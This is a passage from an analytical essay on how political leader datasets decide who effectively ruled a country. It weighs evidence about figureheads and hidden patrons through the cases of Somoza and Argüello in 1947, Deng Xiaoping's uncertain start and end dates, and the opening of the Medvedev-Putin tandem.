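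The two columns are not fully independent. The compilers first divided each country's history at every change of leader in Archigos and then asked the experts to criticise the result. The experts could object that a new leader had not brought a major change in who held power, but they rarely did. Perhaps Archigos was usually right, or perhaps experts facing a long survey accepted a plausible draft. The compilers also keep only the leader who ruled longest in each calendar year, so the columns cannot show disagreements about shorter spells in power.

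Naming the wrong leader could cause more errors in this survey than in an ordinary leader dataset, because the experts answered about half of its 27 questions separately for three parts of the population: those whose loyalty the leader can rely on, those who support him for now, and everyone else. If the survey named Héctor Trujillo as leader in the 1950s, an officer loyal only to Rafael would not count as a reliable supporter, and the leader's bloc would look weaker even though nothing in the country had changed. Schulz and Kelsall's data include the Dominican Republic from 1946, so a reader can check which name each column gives for the years after 1952.

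### Rulers nobody has detected

Coders can list a hidden ruler only if some source has exposed him. Somoza's control over Argüello became obvious when Somoza removed him. A patron whose president always obeys may never have to show his power, so the arrangements that work best may leave the least evidence. The counts are therefore lower bounds for hidden rule, unless coders have also credited retired leaders with power they no longer had. Baturo and Mikhaylov point out that it is not always clear whether a president is a figurehead or just the weaker of two partners, so such mistakes are possible.

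Two teams working independently could estimate how many hidden rulers both had missed. Suppose one team found 60, the other found 50, and 40 were on both lists. The second team would have found two thirds of the rulers on the first team's list. If its 50 were also two thirds of all hidden rulers, the total would be 75. The two lists together contain 70 rulers, so five would be missing from both.

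This calculation assumes that each team is as likely to find a ruler the other team found as one the other team missed. But a patron who left few traces is likely to escape both teams, so the true number missed would be higher than the estimate. The existing datasets do not allow even this estimate, because so many of them started from the names in Archigos.

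## What evidence shows who gives the orders?

A coder who suspects that a president is a figurehead can look at who appoints and dismisses officials, who prevails when the president and the suspected patron disagree, whom the army and security services obey, who controls access to the president, and whom officials bring decisions to. Each kind of evidence can mislead. Nicaragua in May 1947 is a useful case because the surviving records bear on all five.

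Somoza had ruled Nicaragua since 1936. According to *The Somoza Era, 1936-74*, in the Library of Congress's Country Studies, he had his party nominate the elderly Argüello, believing he could control him from behind the scenes. Argüello became president on 1 May 1947. Somoza remained head of the National Guard, which was the country's army and also came to run its railways, radio, telegraph and tax collection. After Argüello's measures began to threaten Somoza's power, the Guard overthrew Argüello on 26 May.

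### Appointments and dismissals

Officials have good reason to obey whoever can end their careers. In February 1988 Panama's president, Eric Arturo Delvalle, announced that he was dismissing General Manuel Noriega, the head of the armed forces. Noriega kept his command, and the National Assembly removed Delvalle the next day. The attempt showed that Delvalle could not use his formal authority to dismiss the general.

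A formal appointment can mislead about who made the decision. Nicaragua's Congress declared Argüello incapacitated and appointed Benjamín Lacayo Sacasa as provisional president, according to Papers Past's *Nicaraguan Coup*, a newspaper report from that week. On the day of the coup, Somoza insisted to the American chargé d'affaires that the idea had come entirely from Congress, although he admitted at one point that he might have had some influence (Bernbaum, 1947, *The Chargé in Nicaragua (Bernbaum) to the Secretary of State*). When the chargé asked what he would do if Argüello refused to resign, Somoza smiled and said "there is no food in the Casa Presidencial", the presidential palace.

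A coder can also give too much weight to a dismissal that really was the nominal head's decision. In September 2011 Medvedev dismissed Russia's finance minister, Alexei Kudrin, who had just declared that he would not serve in the cabinet Medvedev was due to lead. Baturo and Mikhaylov describe the dismissal as an angry response to a public snub. A patron might well let a president have his way in such a case. Dismissing someone the patron wanted to keep would be stronger evidence of the president's power.

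A patron who filled the senior posts ten years ago may not need to appoint anyone now, so a list of recent appointments would understate his power. But counting everyone who owes him a job could overstate it, since some will have changed sides.

### Disagreements

In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl wanted to be able to compare two people's power, for instance to rank American senators by their power over foreign policy. His intuitive idea is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Riker (1964) quotes this idea and compares it with rival definitions in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*. An open disagreement between A and B is valuable evidence because it shows what B would otherwise have done.

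Argüello's removal on 26 May does not settle who had ruled since 1 May, although it looks conclusive by this standard. Time reported that he had shown "disturbing symptoms of independence", and Somoza deposed him for it. Argüello was disobeying Somoza, so he was not a figurehead in the usual sense, yet Somoza could end his presidency at any time. A coder has to decide whether ruling means making the decisions or being able to stop whoever makes them. Argüello ruled for those 26 days under the first definition and Somoza under the second.

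Most disagreements between a president and his patron are hard to interpret. The patron may give way on a matter he cares little about, or avoid a fight he expects to lose. A single defeat for the president may only show that his proposal was unpopular. Some quarrels are staged, because both men may gain if voters or foreign governments think the president is independent. The best evidence is a disagreement that damaged both sides and concerned something important, such as command of the army.

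### The army and security services

If soldiers obey the patron against the president's orders, the president's other powers matter little. Somoza told Bernbaum that the commanders and men of the Guard in most of the country's departments had unanimously answered his call to come to Managua. Somoza had just carried out the coup and was boasting, but the embassy had separately reported a large influx of troops. The Guard was not entirely united. Somoza confirmed that he had arrested several generals and colonels who supported the president, and Papers Past reports that 11 loyal officers took refuge with Argüello in the Mexican embassy and about 20 more in other embassies and legations.

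This evidence helps little in a country where the army obeys the law, because soldiers there obey whoever holds the presidency. A change of officeholder provides better evidence. Postcommunist Regimes, a glossary of terms for the politics of formerly communist countries, distinguishes a state's secret service, which answers to an institution, from a patron's secret service, which answers to a person. If the intelligence chief still reports to the former president a year after the handover, the service is probably a patron's.

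The commander of a country's army is not always its ruler. After Somoza's assassination in Nicaragua in 1956, his son Luis became president and his younger son Anastasio took over the National Guard. Country Studies credits Luis's government with allowing some freedoms and restoring the ban on re-election, so Luis seems to have been more than his brother's figurehead. From 1963 to 1967, trusted friends of the family held the presidency while Anastasio kept command of the Guard. That command suggests Anastasio ruled in those years, but Luis was alive until 1967, and the power may have belonged to the family more than to either brother.

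### Access to the nominal head

Someone who decides which papers and visitors reach the president can influence his decisions without giving him orders. On the night of the coup, Somoza advised the American chargé not to visit Argüello, citing "trigger happy" troops. The next time they spoke, he promised to telephone the palace guard and authorise the visit. A president whose visitors need a general's permission is close to being a prisoner, and most coders will never have evidence this strong about access.

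Ordinarily, though, somebody has to control a busy leader's diary, and that person may be carrying out the leader's wishes. In the Soviet Union, Konstantin Chernenko ran the General Department, which handled the party leadership's paperwork. Baturo and Mikhaylov quote an analyst who noted in 1982 that Chernenko was making the most of this post and had stood next to Brezhnev at a state funeral, a row ahead of another senior figure, Andrei Kirilenko. The analyst was right that Chernenko was close to Brezhnev, but Chernenko's position depended largely on him. When Brezhnev died that November, the party chose Yuri Andropov as his successor, and Chernenko became leader only after Andropov died in 1984.

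Access is most informative when the nominal head is ill, old or isolated, because he has few other ways to learn what is happening. It is less informative about a president who travels, reads widely and can telephone anyone he likes.

### Where officials take their decisions

Ministers and diplomats usually know whose approval they need. During the coup, the American chargé and the military attaché went to Somoza's residence to deliver Washington's objections. Earlier that month, Somoza had asked the embassy to witness a signed declaration of his loyalty to the president. A president does not normally need such a document from the head of his own army, let alone one witnessed by a foreign embassy.

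The dismissal of Otto von Bismarck shows how the route of official business can mislead. An order of 1852 required Prussian ministers to consult the minister president before they advised the king. By 1890 Bismarck had held that post for most of three decades and was also German chancellor, so anyone tracing official business would have concluded that he ruled. The young emperor, Wilhelm II, wanted the order revoked so that he could deal with ministers directly. Bismarck resisted, Wilhelm demanded his resignation, and Bismarck left office in March 1890. Officials had been bringing him their business with the monarch's permission, which the monarch could withdraw. Wilhelm's grandfather had relied on Bismarck so heavily that he might never have dared to dismiss him, so Bismarck could have been the effective ruler a few years earlier.

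Officials may also consult someone because he is an expert or is easier to reach than the president. A coder should therefore check whether the president can still refuse after the consultation or whether everyone treats the matter as settled.

A coder should consider whether the five tests rest on separate events, not just how many point to the same person. In Nicaragua all five point to Somoza, but largely because of one event, the coup of 26 May. Five separate episodes over several years would be much stronger evidence of continuous rule.

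### Obedience in advance

All five tests work best when somebody resists. People adjust their behaviour to what they expect a powerful person or group to do, so a ruler whom everyone obeys in advance may give no visible orders. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions in the 1930s and returned to it in a chapter of *Man and His Government* (1963).

Friedrich's example was the British Foreign Office. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official there, said privately that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich replied that officials considered almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to each move. They avoided reversals because they predicted the reactions correctly. Before the First World War, for instance, Foreign Secretary Edward Grey hesitated to say that Britain would fight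 beside France and Russia, because he believed the announcement would bring down the cabinet.

Friedrich concluded that one visible reversal is a sign of much wider influence by whoever caused it. By this reasoning, a coder can treat Argüello's removal as evidence about the presidents who followed him. Lacayo Sacasa and Víctor Román Reyes, Somoza's uncle, both knew what had happened to the last president who disobeyed. But the rule shows only that somebody's reactions mattered. Parliament limited what the Foreign Office could do but did not run British foreign policy, and a patron may likewise have a veto over a president who otherwise governs for himself.

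Herbert Simon's 1953 paper *Notes on the Observation and Measurement of Political Power* treats identifying who holds power as a problem of cause and effect. Simon takes influence to be asymmetrical, in that one person's behaviour determines another's. If a president drops a plan because he expects the general to object, the general has influenced him before doing anything, so the order of events no longer shows who influenced whom. Simon also points out that beliefs about power help to create it. If every minister expects the general to win, none will back the president, and the general will win. This gives coders a reason to study what insiders believe, through expert surveys or analysis of officials' speeches, even though insiders can be wrong.

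It is also hard to tell who gives the orders when a figurehead shares his patron's views. Román Reyes may have obeyed his nephew or simply wanted the same policies, and the record would look the same either way. On Dahl's definition, a patron exercises no power over a president who would have made the same decision anyway, though the patron might still be able to stop him from making a different one. Postcommunist Regimes defines a political front man as someone with formal power who "cannot use it according to his own will", so a president who agrees with his patron is still a front man if he could not have acted otherwise. This definition is sensible, but applying it requires judging what would have happened if the two had disagreed.

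The absence of open quarrels is therefore weak evidence that a president is a figurehead. Suppose a figurehead has a 5 per cent chance of an open quarrel with his patron in any year, and an independent president with an ambitious predecessor has a 20 per cent chance. The probability of four years without a quarrel is then 81 per cent for the figurehead (0.95⁴) and 41 per cent for the independent president (0.8⁴). After four such years, a coder who began with even odds would think the president about twice as likely to be a figurehead as to be independent, which is hardly enough to override a default rule.

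Occasions when the patron changed his mind may help show who gives the orders. A president who merely happens to share his patron's views has no reason to change them in the same week. If he repeatedly reverses himself straight after the patron does, with no news that could explain both changes, he is probably following instructions. A patron's illness or long absence can be informative for the same reason, although a well-trained figurehead may carry on as before.

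### A model of formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain how someone with the legal right to decide can lose control without a threat or coup. In their model, a superior with formal authority and a subordinate must choose one of several projects or do nothing. The projects look alike to anyone who has not studied them, and at least one would be disastrous for both people, so neither wants to choose at random.

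The superior learns the projects' payoffs with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior is informed, he chooses the project he likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite, and the superior approves it because their interests overlap enough that this is better than doing nothing. The superior's choice therefore prevails with probability E and the subordinate's with probability (1 − E)e.

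With E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, the possibilities are as follows.

| Who is informed | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | The superior's choice prevails |
| Only the superior | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | The superior's choice prevails |
| Only the subordinate | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | The subordinate's choice prevails |
| Neither | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | Nothing is done |

The subordinate in effect decides 81 per cent of matters and the superior 10 per cent. This describes some figureheads well, such as an old or isolated president who keeps every legal power but signs what his staff put in front of him because he knows too little to choose anything else.

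Aghion and Tirole let both people choose how much effort to put into becoming informed. Let E be the probability that the superior becomes informed, and e the probability that the subordinate does. The superior gains B from his own favourite project and αB from the subordinate's, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. Leaving aside the burden of his effort, he expects to gain EB + (1 − E)eαB, so his expected gain rises by (1 − αe)B per unit of E. With e = 0.9, this is 0.82B if their interests mostly differ (α = 0.2) but only 0.28B if they mostly agree (α = 0.8). A superior with a like-minded subordinate has little reason to look closely, so a coder will seldom see him intervene.

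If b is what the subordinate gains from his own favourite project, becoming informed is worth (1 − E)b to him per unit. The more closely the superior watches, the less the subordinate gains from working out what to do, because the superior is more likely to overrule him. A superior may therefore choose to be less well informed to encourage initiative. Having too many subordinates to supervise has a similar effect.

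The model depends on assumptions that often fail in politics. It treats the two probabilities as independent, but a chief of staff who controls the president's papers can both raise his own e and lower the president's E. It also assumes that an informed superior always gets his way. Argüello knew what he wanted and had the legal right to decide, but Somoza had the troops. Finally, the model leaves out anticipated reactions, because the subordinate never worries about what will happen if the superior later discovers what he approved.

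Counting decisions can also identify the wrong ruler, because it treats all matters as equally important. Suppose a patron is the superior, meaning he can overrule the president. Of 100 matters, he studies the ten most important and ignores the rest. The president is informed about nine in ten of the other 90, and so decides 81, the same share as before. Most people would still say that the patron ruled, because he chose the ministers and generals while the president settled the road budget.

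### Shadow directors and commanders

Courts also have to identify people who exercise power without the title. Section 251 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as a person whose directions or instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow. The purpose is to stop people from avoiding a director's legal duties by running a company through obedient directors. The word "accustomed" means that a court looks for a pattern, so one instruction is not enough.

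Under the act, a person does not become a shadow director merely because the directors follow advice he gives in a professional capacity. A board can therefore always take its solicitor's legal advice without making her a shadow director. The exemption no longer protects her if she also tells the board whom to hire and which suppliers to pay. Coders will need a similar distinction for AI advisers.

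In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), the Court of Appeal read the definition of a shadow director broadly. It said the aim was to identify people with real influence over the company's affairs. That influence need not cover everything the company does, and the directors need not have surrendered their judgement completely. On this reading, a company could have several shadow directors. This is reasonable for a law about liability, but a dataset that names one ruler per country would need further rules to use it.

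The law of command responsibility is stricter. It holds military and civilian leaders criminally responsible for crimes by people under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to act. In a case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined effective control as the material ability to prevent the crimes or punish those who committed them, whether or not the accused had been formally appointed. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić as the camp's actual commander. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, an important figure in the local war effort, because the evidence did not show that he commanded the camp or its guards. In 2001, the appeal judges rejected the prosecutors' argument that substantial influence should be enough.

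The effective control and shadow director tests give different answers for Argüello's 26 days in office. Somoza had effective control over the Guard, and he used it to arrest the president's supporters. But Argüello's government was plainly not accustomed to following Somoza's instructions, so he would not have been its shadow director. Effective control depends on what a person can do, while shadow directorship depends on what other people habitually do. The effective control test therefore works better when people obey without waiting for orders. It is less suited to deciding how much of a government someone runs, because a general can control his soldiers and still have no say over taxes.

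Coders could draw a test from each. They could require a pattern of obedience over several important matters before overriding a default rule, and not count professional advice on its own. They could also ask whether the suspected ruler had the material ability to stop or punish a president who disobeyed. A person who passes both tests is very likely to be the effective ruler. If he passes only one, as Somoza does in May 1947, the entry should record the doubt and which test he failed.

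### The evidence that courts can obtain

Unlike coders, courts can force people to give evidence. When an English company fails, its liquidator can ask a court to summon people who know about its affairs and make them produce documents. These may include emails showing that the directors asked the same outsider for permission every week. Witnesses testify under oath, face questions from opposing lawyers, and can go to prison for lying. International courts depend more on the cooperation of governments, but they can still spend years hearing evidence about a single camp or commander.

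Coders rely largely on what others have published, and the most revealing papers may stay secret for decades. The chargé's account of his talk with Somoza was confidential when he sent it, and the State Department published it only later. The delay did little harm here because the coup was public and Time was already reporting that Somoza had never intended to be anything but the boss. If Argüello had obeyed Somoza, there would have been no coup to report, and coders would have needed the secret papers far more.

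If prosecutors cannot prove effective control beyond reasonable doubt, judges acquit without having to say who was in command, but coders of a dataset like Archigos must name a ruler for every date. If they required the criminal standard of proof before listing anyone other than the formal officeholder, they would list many figureheads as rulers despite good evidence against it. The civil standard, that a claim is more likely true than not, suits them better. It will sometimes lead them to replace a genuine ruler with a supposed patron, so they should revisit such entries when archives open.

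## When did Deng Xiaoping rule China?

Deng Xiaoping was never China's head of state or premier, and he did not lead the Communist Party in the years when he is said to have ruled. He was a veteran of the revolution that brought the party to power in 1949. Mao Zedong, the party's chairman, removed him from office twice. Mao died in September 1976, the party restored Deng to his posts in July 1977, and Deng died on 19 February 1997. A leader dataset must include the exact dates, between 1977 and 1997, when he became the effective ruler and when he stopped.

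Deng's highest post was chairman of the Central Military Commission, through which the party commands the army. He held it from 28 June 1981 to 9 November 1989, according to Military Wiki's *Deng Xiaoping*. He gave up a parallel state post the following spring. After that, his only official position was chairman of China's bridge association (UPI, 1997).

| Person | Main posts |
|---|---|
| Hua Guofeng | Premier, February 1976 to September 1980; party chairman and chairman of the Central Military Commission, October 1976 to June 1981 |
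| Hu Yaobang | Party chairman, June 1981 to September 1982; general secretary until January 1987 |
| Zhao Ziyang | Premier, September 1980 to November 1987; general secretary, January 1987 to June 1989 |
| Jiang Zemin | General secretary, June 1989 to November 2002; chairman of the Central Military Commission from November 1989; president, March 1993 to March 2003 |
| Deng Xiaoping | Vice-premier, 1977 to 1980; army chief of staff, 1977 to early 1980; chairman of the Central Military Commission, June 1981 to November 1989 |

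A coder who went by the top party post would record Hua as ruler for 4.7 years, Hu for 5.6, Zhao for 2.4 and Jiang for 13.4, and would never record Deng.

### Evidence that Deng ruled

The clearest evidence concerns the choice of party leader. On 31 May 1989 Deng told Li Peng and Yao Yilin that Jiang Zemin would be promoted over them to lead the party. Both men sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's innermost body. The Central Committee did not elect Jiang until more than three weeks later. *Politics at the 'Core'* (Teiwes 2023), written while Jiang was still in power, cites the talk from Deng's published works. Party editors had a motive to publish it, since Deng's backing strengthened Jiang, but they are unlikely to have invented a scene in which one man gave away the party's highest office.

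Deng had already removed two general secretaries, both his chosen successors. Hu resigned in January 1987 after student protests, and Zhao lost his post in June 1989 after opposing martial law. In remarks that the Central Committee circulated in 1992, Deng said the two had failed over "bourgeois liberalization", the party's term for Western liberal ideas, and not over the economy. The removals are not conclusive evidence of Deng's control, because other senior figures had also wanted Hu to go, and a ruler with complete control might have kept a successor he had spent years preparing.

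The decision to use force in 1989 is harder to document. On 17 May the Standing Committee met at Deng's house to discuss martial law. In his posthumous memoirs, Zhao says that its five members split two against two with one neutral, that they took no formal vote, and that Deng made the decision. Zhao lost the argument and spent the rest of his life under house arrest, so he was not an impartial witness. Several retired generals who objected to sending in the army wrote to the Central Military Commission, which Deng chaired. The most detailed account of the order to clear Tiananmen Square in early June comes from *The Tiananmen Papers*, a collection whose authenticity scholars dispute. Accounts of the exact sequence of orders rely largely on that collection, but there is other evidence that Deng approved the use of force.

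Zhao also disclosed a secret party decision to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev on 16 May 1989, at the height of the protests. When Deng left the Standing Committee in November 1987, the Central Committee had agreed to keep referring the most important questions to him. Some of Zhao's opponents thought he disclosed this to blame Deng for the crisis, which Zhao denied. It is unclear from the decision whether Deng chose the policy himself or merely approved what the Standing Committee already wanted. But the decision is a problem for any rule that lists the general secretary as China's ruler, because Zhao held that office when he told Gorbachev that someone else had the final word.

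By January 1992 Deng was 87 and held no party or state office. Opponents of rapid market reform had gained ground in Beijing since 1989, and he toured Shenzhen and other southern cities calling for faster change. In an essay that year, which DeLong reposted in *READING*, the historian Roderick MacFarquhar compared this to the way Mao sometimes campaigned outside the capital. The Central Committee circulated Deng's remarks as its second document of the year, and in October a party congress endorsed a "socialist market economy". Deng needed to campaign because the leaders in Beijing did not simply obey him, but they did change course under his pressure even though he had no formal authority over them.

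### How far other elders limited him

Deng was one of several elderly revolutionaries who kept a say in important decisions whatever posts they held. The most senior of the others was Chen Yun, an economic planner who wanted markets to play a much smaller role than Deng did. Some scholars therefore describe Deng as the leading member of a group of elders who had to bargain with one another.

The early 1990s provide some support for this. *Political Factions and Spicy Ginger*, an article on the networks of retired Chinese leaders, says that Deng considered replacing Jiang as general secretary, as he had replaced Hu and Zhao. Jiang survived partly because he was attentive to the elders, two of whom, Li Xiannian and Bo Yibo, were particularly important patrons. The article also credits Deng and the elders jointly for Jiang's appointment in 1989, but its source for this is *The Tiananmen Papers*.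 If Deng wanted to dismiss Jiang and the other elders dissuaded him, he could not always remove a party leader at will. But he may just as easily have changed his mind because Jiang came round to faster reform.

Teiwes thinks that Deng had far less power than Mao and was more willing to consult others, but that he "never lost a battle he decided to contest". This covers only the battles Deng chose, and he may have avoided those he expected to lose. In the three years before the southern tour, he put up with economic policies closer to Chen's preferences than to his own, which suggests that he sometimes did.

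Chen and Deng had worked together to bring down Hua, but Marshal Ye Jianying's nephew said this was the only thing they agreed on. Even Chen could be wrong about who had made a decision. He believed Hua had kept him off the Politburo in 1977, and learned only around the time of Hua's removal that Deng had done it.

Chen's influence did not make him the ruler. He could slow Deng's policies, but there is no sign that he could choose the party leader without Deng or send the army into Beijing. A dataset that allows joint rulers could flag the other elders' influence as a source of uncertainty, but if only one ruler can be listed for the 1980s, there is no better candidate than Deng.

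### 1978, 1980 or 1981?

Hua was party chairman, premier and head of the Central Military Commission when he presided over the Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting in December 1978. The party's official history nonetheless treats that meeting as the moment when Deng took control and launched economic reform, and it portrays Hua as a weak leader too attached to Mao's ideas. Country Studies' *Political Realignments at the Party Center* similarly calls him a relatively minor figure who filled the gap between Mao's radicals and the leaders who came after them.

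Teiwes (2024), in *Understanding Elite Politics Through Relentless Research*, argues that the official history is badly wrong. He relies on a day-by-day chronology of Hua's career by Warren Sun, who spent more than 25 years collecting party documents, memoirs and interviews. The chronology suggests that Hua and Deng jointly planned the plenum, and the long work conference before it, to turn the party's attention to economic development.

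They then lost control of the conference. On 25 November Hua impressed the delegates by announcing that the party would reverse several unjust political verdicts from the Mao years. Within a day, two liberal delegates had decided to attack the "two whatevers", a pledge in a 1977 editorial to uphold whatever Mao had decided. The criticism hurt Hua because the editorial had appeared while he was leader. Deng could have joined in if he had been trying to replace Hua. Instead, he asked for the criticism to be limited, proposed that the Politburo members under attack keep their seats, and told the drafters of his closing speech to leave the subject out.

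Hua continued to make policy after the plenum. Wu Nansheng, the first head of the Shenzhen special economic zone, recalled that Hua approved Guangdong province's proposals for such zones in April 1979. Hua also took the first steps towards allowing peasant households to farm under contract, though Deng later got the credit for both policies.

Such misattributions are a serious problem for a coder, because the people who defeated Hua also controlled the published record. Gu Mu, who worked on opening China to foreign trade, hardly mentions Hua in his memoirs, and later admitted that he had to credit everything to Deng. Deng's *Selected Works* of 1982 includes a talk he gave in Jilin province in September 1978, which opens with an attack on the "two whatevers". The official chronology of Deng's life, published 22 years later, places the attack two thirds of the way through a talk that is mostly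 about the economy. A coder who read only the 1982 version would think that Deng was already campaigning against Hua. The historian Joseph Torigian, in ChinaTalk's *Elite Power Struggles in the CCP*, urges great care with such material and says that such formulations have not usually been attacks on the top leader.

Sun's evidence has weaknesses too. Teiwes reviewed it favourably, but he is writing a book with Sun on the same events, so his review is not an independent check. Some of the testimony comes from Hua's widow and sons, and the sources rarely show what happened inside the Standing Committee. But the case against a transfer of power in December 1978 rests on many kinds of source, including official ones written by people who had no reason to flatter Hua.

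Deng's role in military and foreign affairs is a better argument for an early start. China invaded Vietnam on 17 February 1979, a few weeks after Deng told President Jimmy Carter of the plan in Washington. Teiwes doubts that Deng exercised much hands-on leadership under Hua, but makes an exception for the military. Deng has a good claim from early 1979 under Chatterton and colleagues' rule that foreign policy decides such cases, though Hua was still approving economic zones. Listing both as joint rulers for 1979 would fit the evidence better than choosing one.

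By the end of March 1979 Hua was already deferring to Deng. Hua was due to close a party conference on theory, and Deng asked him to deliver a speech defending party control and the dictatorship of the proletariat. By Hua's account to his son, he replied that he did not quite understand the theory and suggested that Deng give the speech himself.

The two men's wishes clearly conflicted only from late 1979, when Deng began what Teiwes calls a "quiet coup". Ye Jianying did not want Hua removed, and Hu and Zhao tried to make his removal less harsh. Deng wanted Hu as the next chairman, but Hu proposed that several leaders take turns in the post. Deng overrode them all. In 1980 Hua also supported giving Peng Zhen, another veteran, a seat on the Standing Committee, but Deng and Chen opposed it and Peng did not get one. Zhao replaced Hua as premier that September. The Politburo then held nine meetings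 at which Hu, on Deng's instructions, led the criticism of Hua. When they ended on 5 December, the Politburo put Hu in charge of its own work and Deng in charge of the Central Military Commission. Hua kept both chairmanships in name until the following June.

This makes 1980 the best-supported year for the start of Deng's rule, and 5 December a defensible day. June 1981 is easy to confirm in any reference book, but using it records Hua as ruler for over six months after others had taken over his work.

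### 1989, the mid-1990s or 1997?

Deng handed the Central Military Commission to Jiang in November 1989, which gave Jiang the top posts in both the party and the army. A coder who ends Deng's rule with his last important office would naturally choose this date. But Deng kept deciding important matters. MacFarquhar reported in 1992 that Deng left daily business to Jiang, Li Peng and their colleagues, and reportedly spent much of his time with his grandchildren and playing bridge. But on major questions, such as how to vote at the United Nations on the use of force against Saddam Hussein, the Standing Committee consulted him and did what he "advised". Deng made his southern tour more than two years after giving up the commission. At the party congress in October 1992, General Yang Baibing and his brother, President Yang Shangkun, lost their positions in the military leadership, and most accounts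 credit Deng with the decision.

Deng's power then faded, and no single event marked its end. He last appeared in public in February 1994. That September, a Central Committee plenum announced that the handover from his generation of leaders to Jiang's was complete, though Jiang's supporters had an interest in saying so. Teiwes describes Deng as the "political boss" into the early 1990s, with Jiang gradually consolidating his position over the decade. The New York Review of Books' review of Ezra Vogel's biography dates the end of Deng's time as top leader to the years just before his death.

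Many contemporaries thought he was powerful to the last. UPI wrote that he "wielded enormous power" without a post, and noted that rumours about his health had sent share prices plunging in Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hong Kong and Tokyo. But investors may have feared a succession struggle, which they could have done even if Deng no longer gave any orders. UPI also considered Jiang's future doubtful. Two days after Deng's death, The Christian Science Monitor's *Deng's Legacy* (1997) compared Jiang with possible rivals such as Qiao Shi and Zhu Rongji. Jiang stayed on as general secretary for more than five years, so he was probably more secure in 1997 than these reports implied.

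Deng's last well-documented changes to national policy and the leadership came in 1992. His rule therefore ended sometime between October 1992 and his death in February 1997. The mid-1990s fit the evidence best, though any exact day is arbitrary. Using the date of his death avoids this problem, but probably lists a frail man as ruler for two or more years after he had stopped ruling.

### How the dates change the data

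Reference works disagree on when Deng ruled. *Chinese leaders* gives him "effective control" from 1978 to 1997 and names Jiang as his successor. New World Encyclopedia's *Deng Xiaoping* calls him de facto leader from 1978 to the early 1990s, and The New York Review of Books dates his rule from 1979. Unlike a leader dataset, none of them has to give exact dates.

The next table shows the length of Deng's rule for each combination of start and end dates. The start dates are the end of the Third Plenum (22 December 1978), the last of the Politburo meetings (5 December 1980) and Deng's appointment to the commission (28 June 1981). For an end in the mid-1990s, the table uses the close of the September 1994 plenum.

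| Start of Deng's rule | Ends November 1989 | Ends September 1994 | Ends February 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | 10.9 years | 15.8 years | 18.2 years |
| December 1980 | 8.9 years | 13.8 years | 16.2 years |
| June 1981 | 8.4 years | 13.3 years | 15.6 years |

The longest of these spells is more than twice the shortest. Because Archigos allows only one ruler at a time, the dates chosen for Deng also change the lengths of Hua's and Jiang's rule. Hua gets 2.2, 4.2 or 4.7 years, depending on when Deng's rule starts. If Jiang's rule ends when he gave up the party leadership in November 2002, he gets 13.0, 8.1 or 5.7 years, depending on when Deng's ends. A later end date for Deng therefore makes Jiang's tenure look fairly ordinary, even though he was general secretary for over 13 years. Deng passes 16 years, the threshold for the longest-lasting five per cent of leaders in the original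 Archigos data, only if his rule began in 1978 or 1980 and lasted until his death.

The choice of end date also affects how Deng's exit is classified. If his rule ended in 1989, he retired voluntarily, but if it ended in 1997, he died in office of natural causes. This difference matters a great deal to a study of whether dictators can retire safely.

The dates chosen for Deng's rule also determine which leader is held responsible for two conflicts. The war with Vietnam is attributed to Deng if his rule began in 1978 and to Hua if it began later. Between July 1995 and March 1996 China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan. If Deng ruled until he died, that crisis is attributed to a man in his nineties who had not appeared in public for more than a year when it started. The dates that best fit the struggle for power, 1980 and the mid-1990s, therefore attribute the Taiwan crisis correctly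 but wrongly assign the Vietnam war to Hua, even though Deng was its leading advocate. A researcher studying war might reasonably prefer an earlier start than one studying tenure.

A coder who counts Deng as ruler after 1989 also needs to treat Jiang consistently. Jiang kept the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission until September 2004, nearly two years after Hu Jintao succeeded him as general secretary. That was also Deng's main formal post while he ruled, but holding it is not enough to settle who ruled in 2003. As with Deng, the coder would need evidence of who prevailed when leaders disagreed.

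Comparing datasets is unlikely to settle Deng's dates, since several of them draw on Archigos. The choice of ruler in the Database of Political Institutions is independent of Archigos, but it lists Zhao instead of Deng, so it omits the person who decided to remove Zhao in 1989.

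## Who ruled Russia between 2008 and 2012?

Unlike Deng, who held none of China's top posts, both men who could be considered Russia's effective ruler in this period held high office. Russia's constitution barred a president from serving more than two terms in a row, and Vladimir Putin's second term ended in 2008. On 10 December 2007 he endorsed Dmitry Medvedev, a deputy prime minister, for the presidency, and Medvedev immediately promised to make Putin prime minister. Medvedev won the March 2008 election with about 70 per cent of the vote. Archontology's *Dmitrij Anatol'evič Medvedev* gives his term as 7 May 2008 to 7 May 2012. Putin became prime minister on 8 May 2008 and returned to the presidency four years later.

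Observers called the arrangement the tandem. Few of its internal documents are public, so researchers have relied on the two men's open disagreements, officials' speeches and expert opinion.

### The division of powers

By law, Medvedev was much more powerful than Putin. The 1993 constitution lets the president dismiss any minister, including the prime minister, at will, according to the Polity IV (2011) report on Russia. The president can issue binding decrees without parliament's approval, and parliament needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. He also directs foreign and security policy. Medvedev seemed to regard these powers as real. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Russia Reform Monitor* (2008) reported that, shortly before the election, he told a Russian magazine that there could not be "two, or three or five" centres of power and that the president governed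 Russia.

Putin's advantages were his party and his appointees. He led United Russia, which had enough seats in the Duma, the lower house, to change the constitution. He had also chosen most of the people any president would have to work through. *In Putin's Shadow* (Rogoża, 2011), a study for a Warsaw research centre, describes how Putin's associates took over the presidential administration, the Federal Security Service and the Security Council in 2008, while his foreign and interior ministers kept their posts. Medvedev placed only a few of his own people, in minor positions. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, a Russian news site noticed in May 2008 that when the two men met in the Kremlin, Putin sat in the chair he had used as president and Medvedev took the visitor's chair, though this may have been habit.

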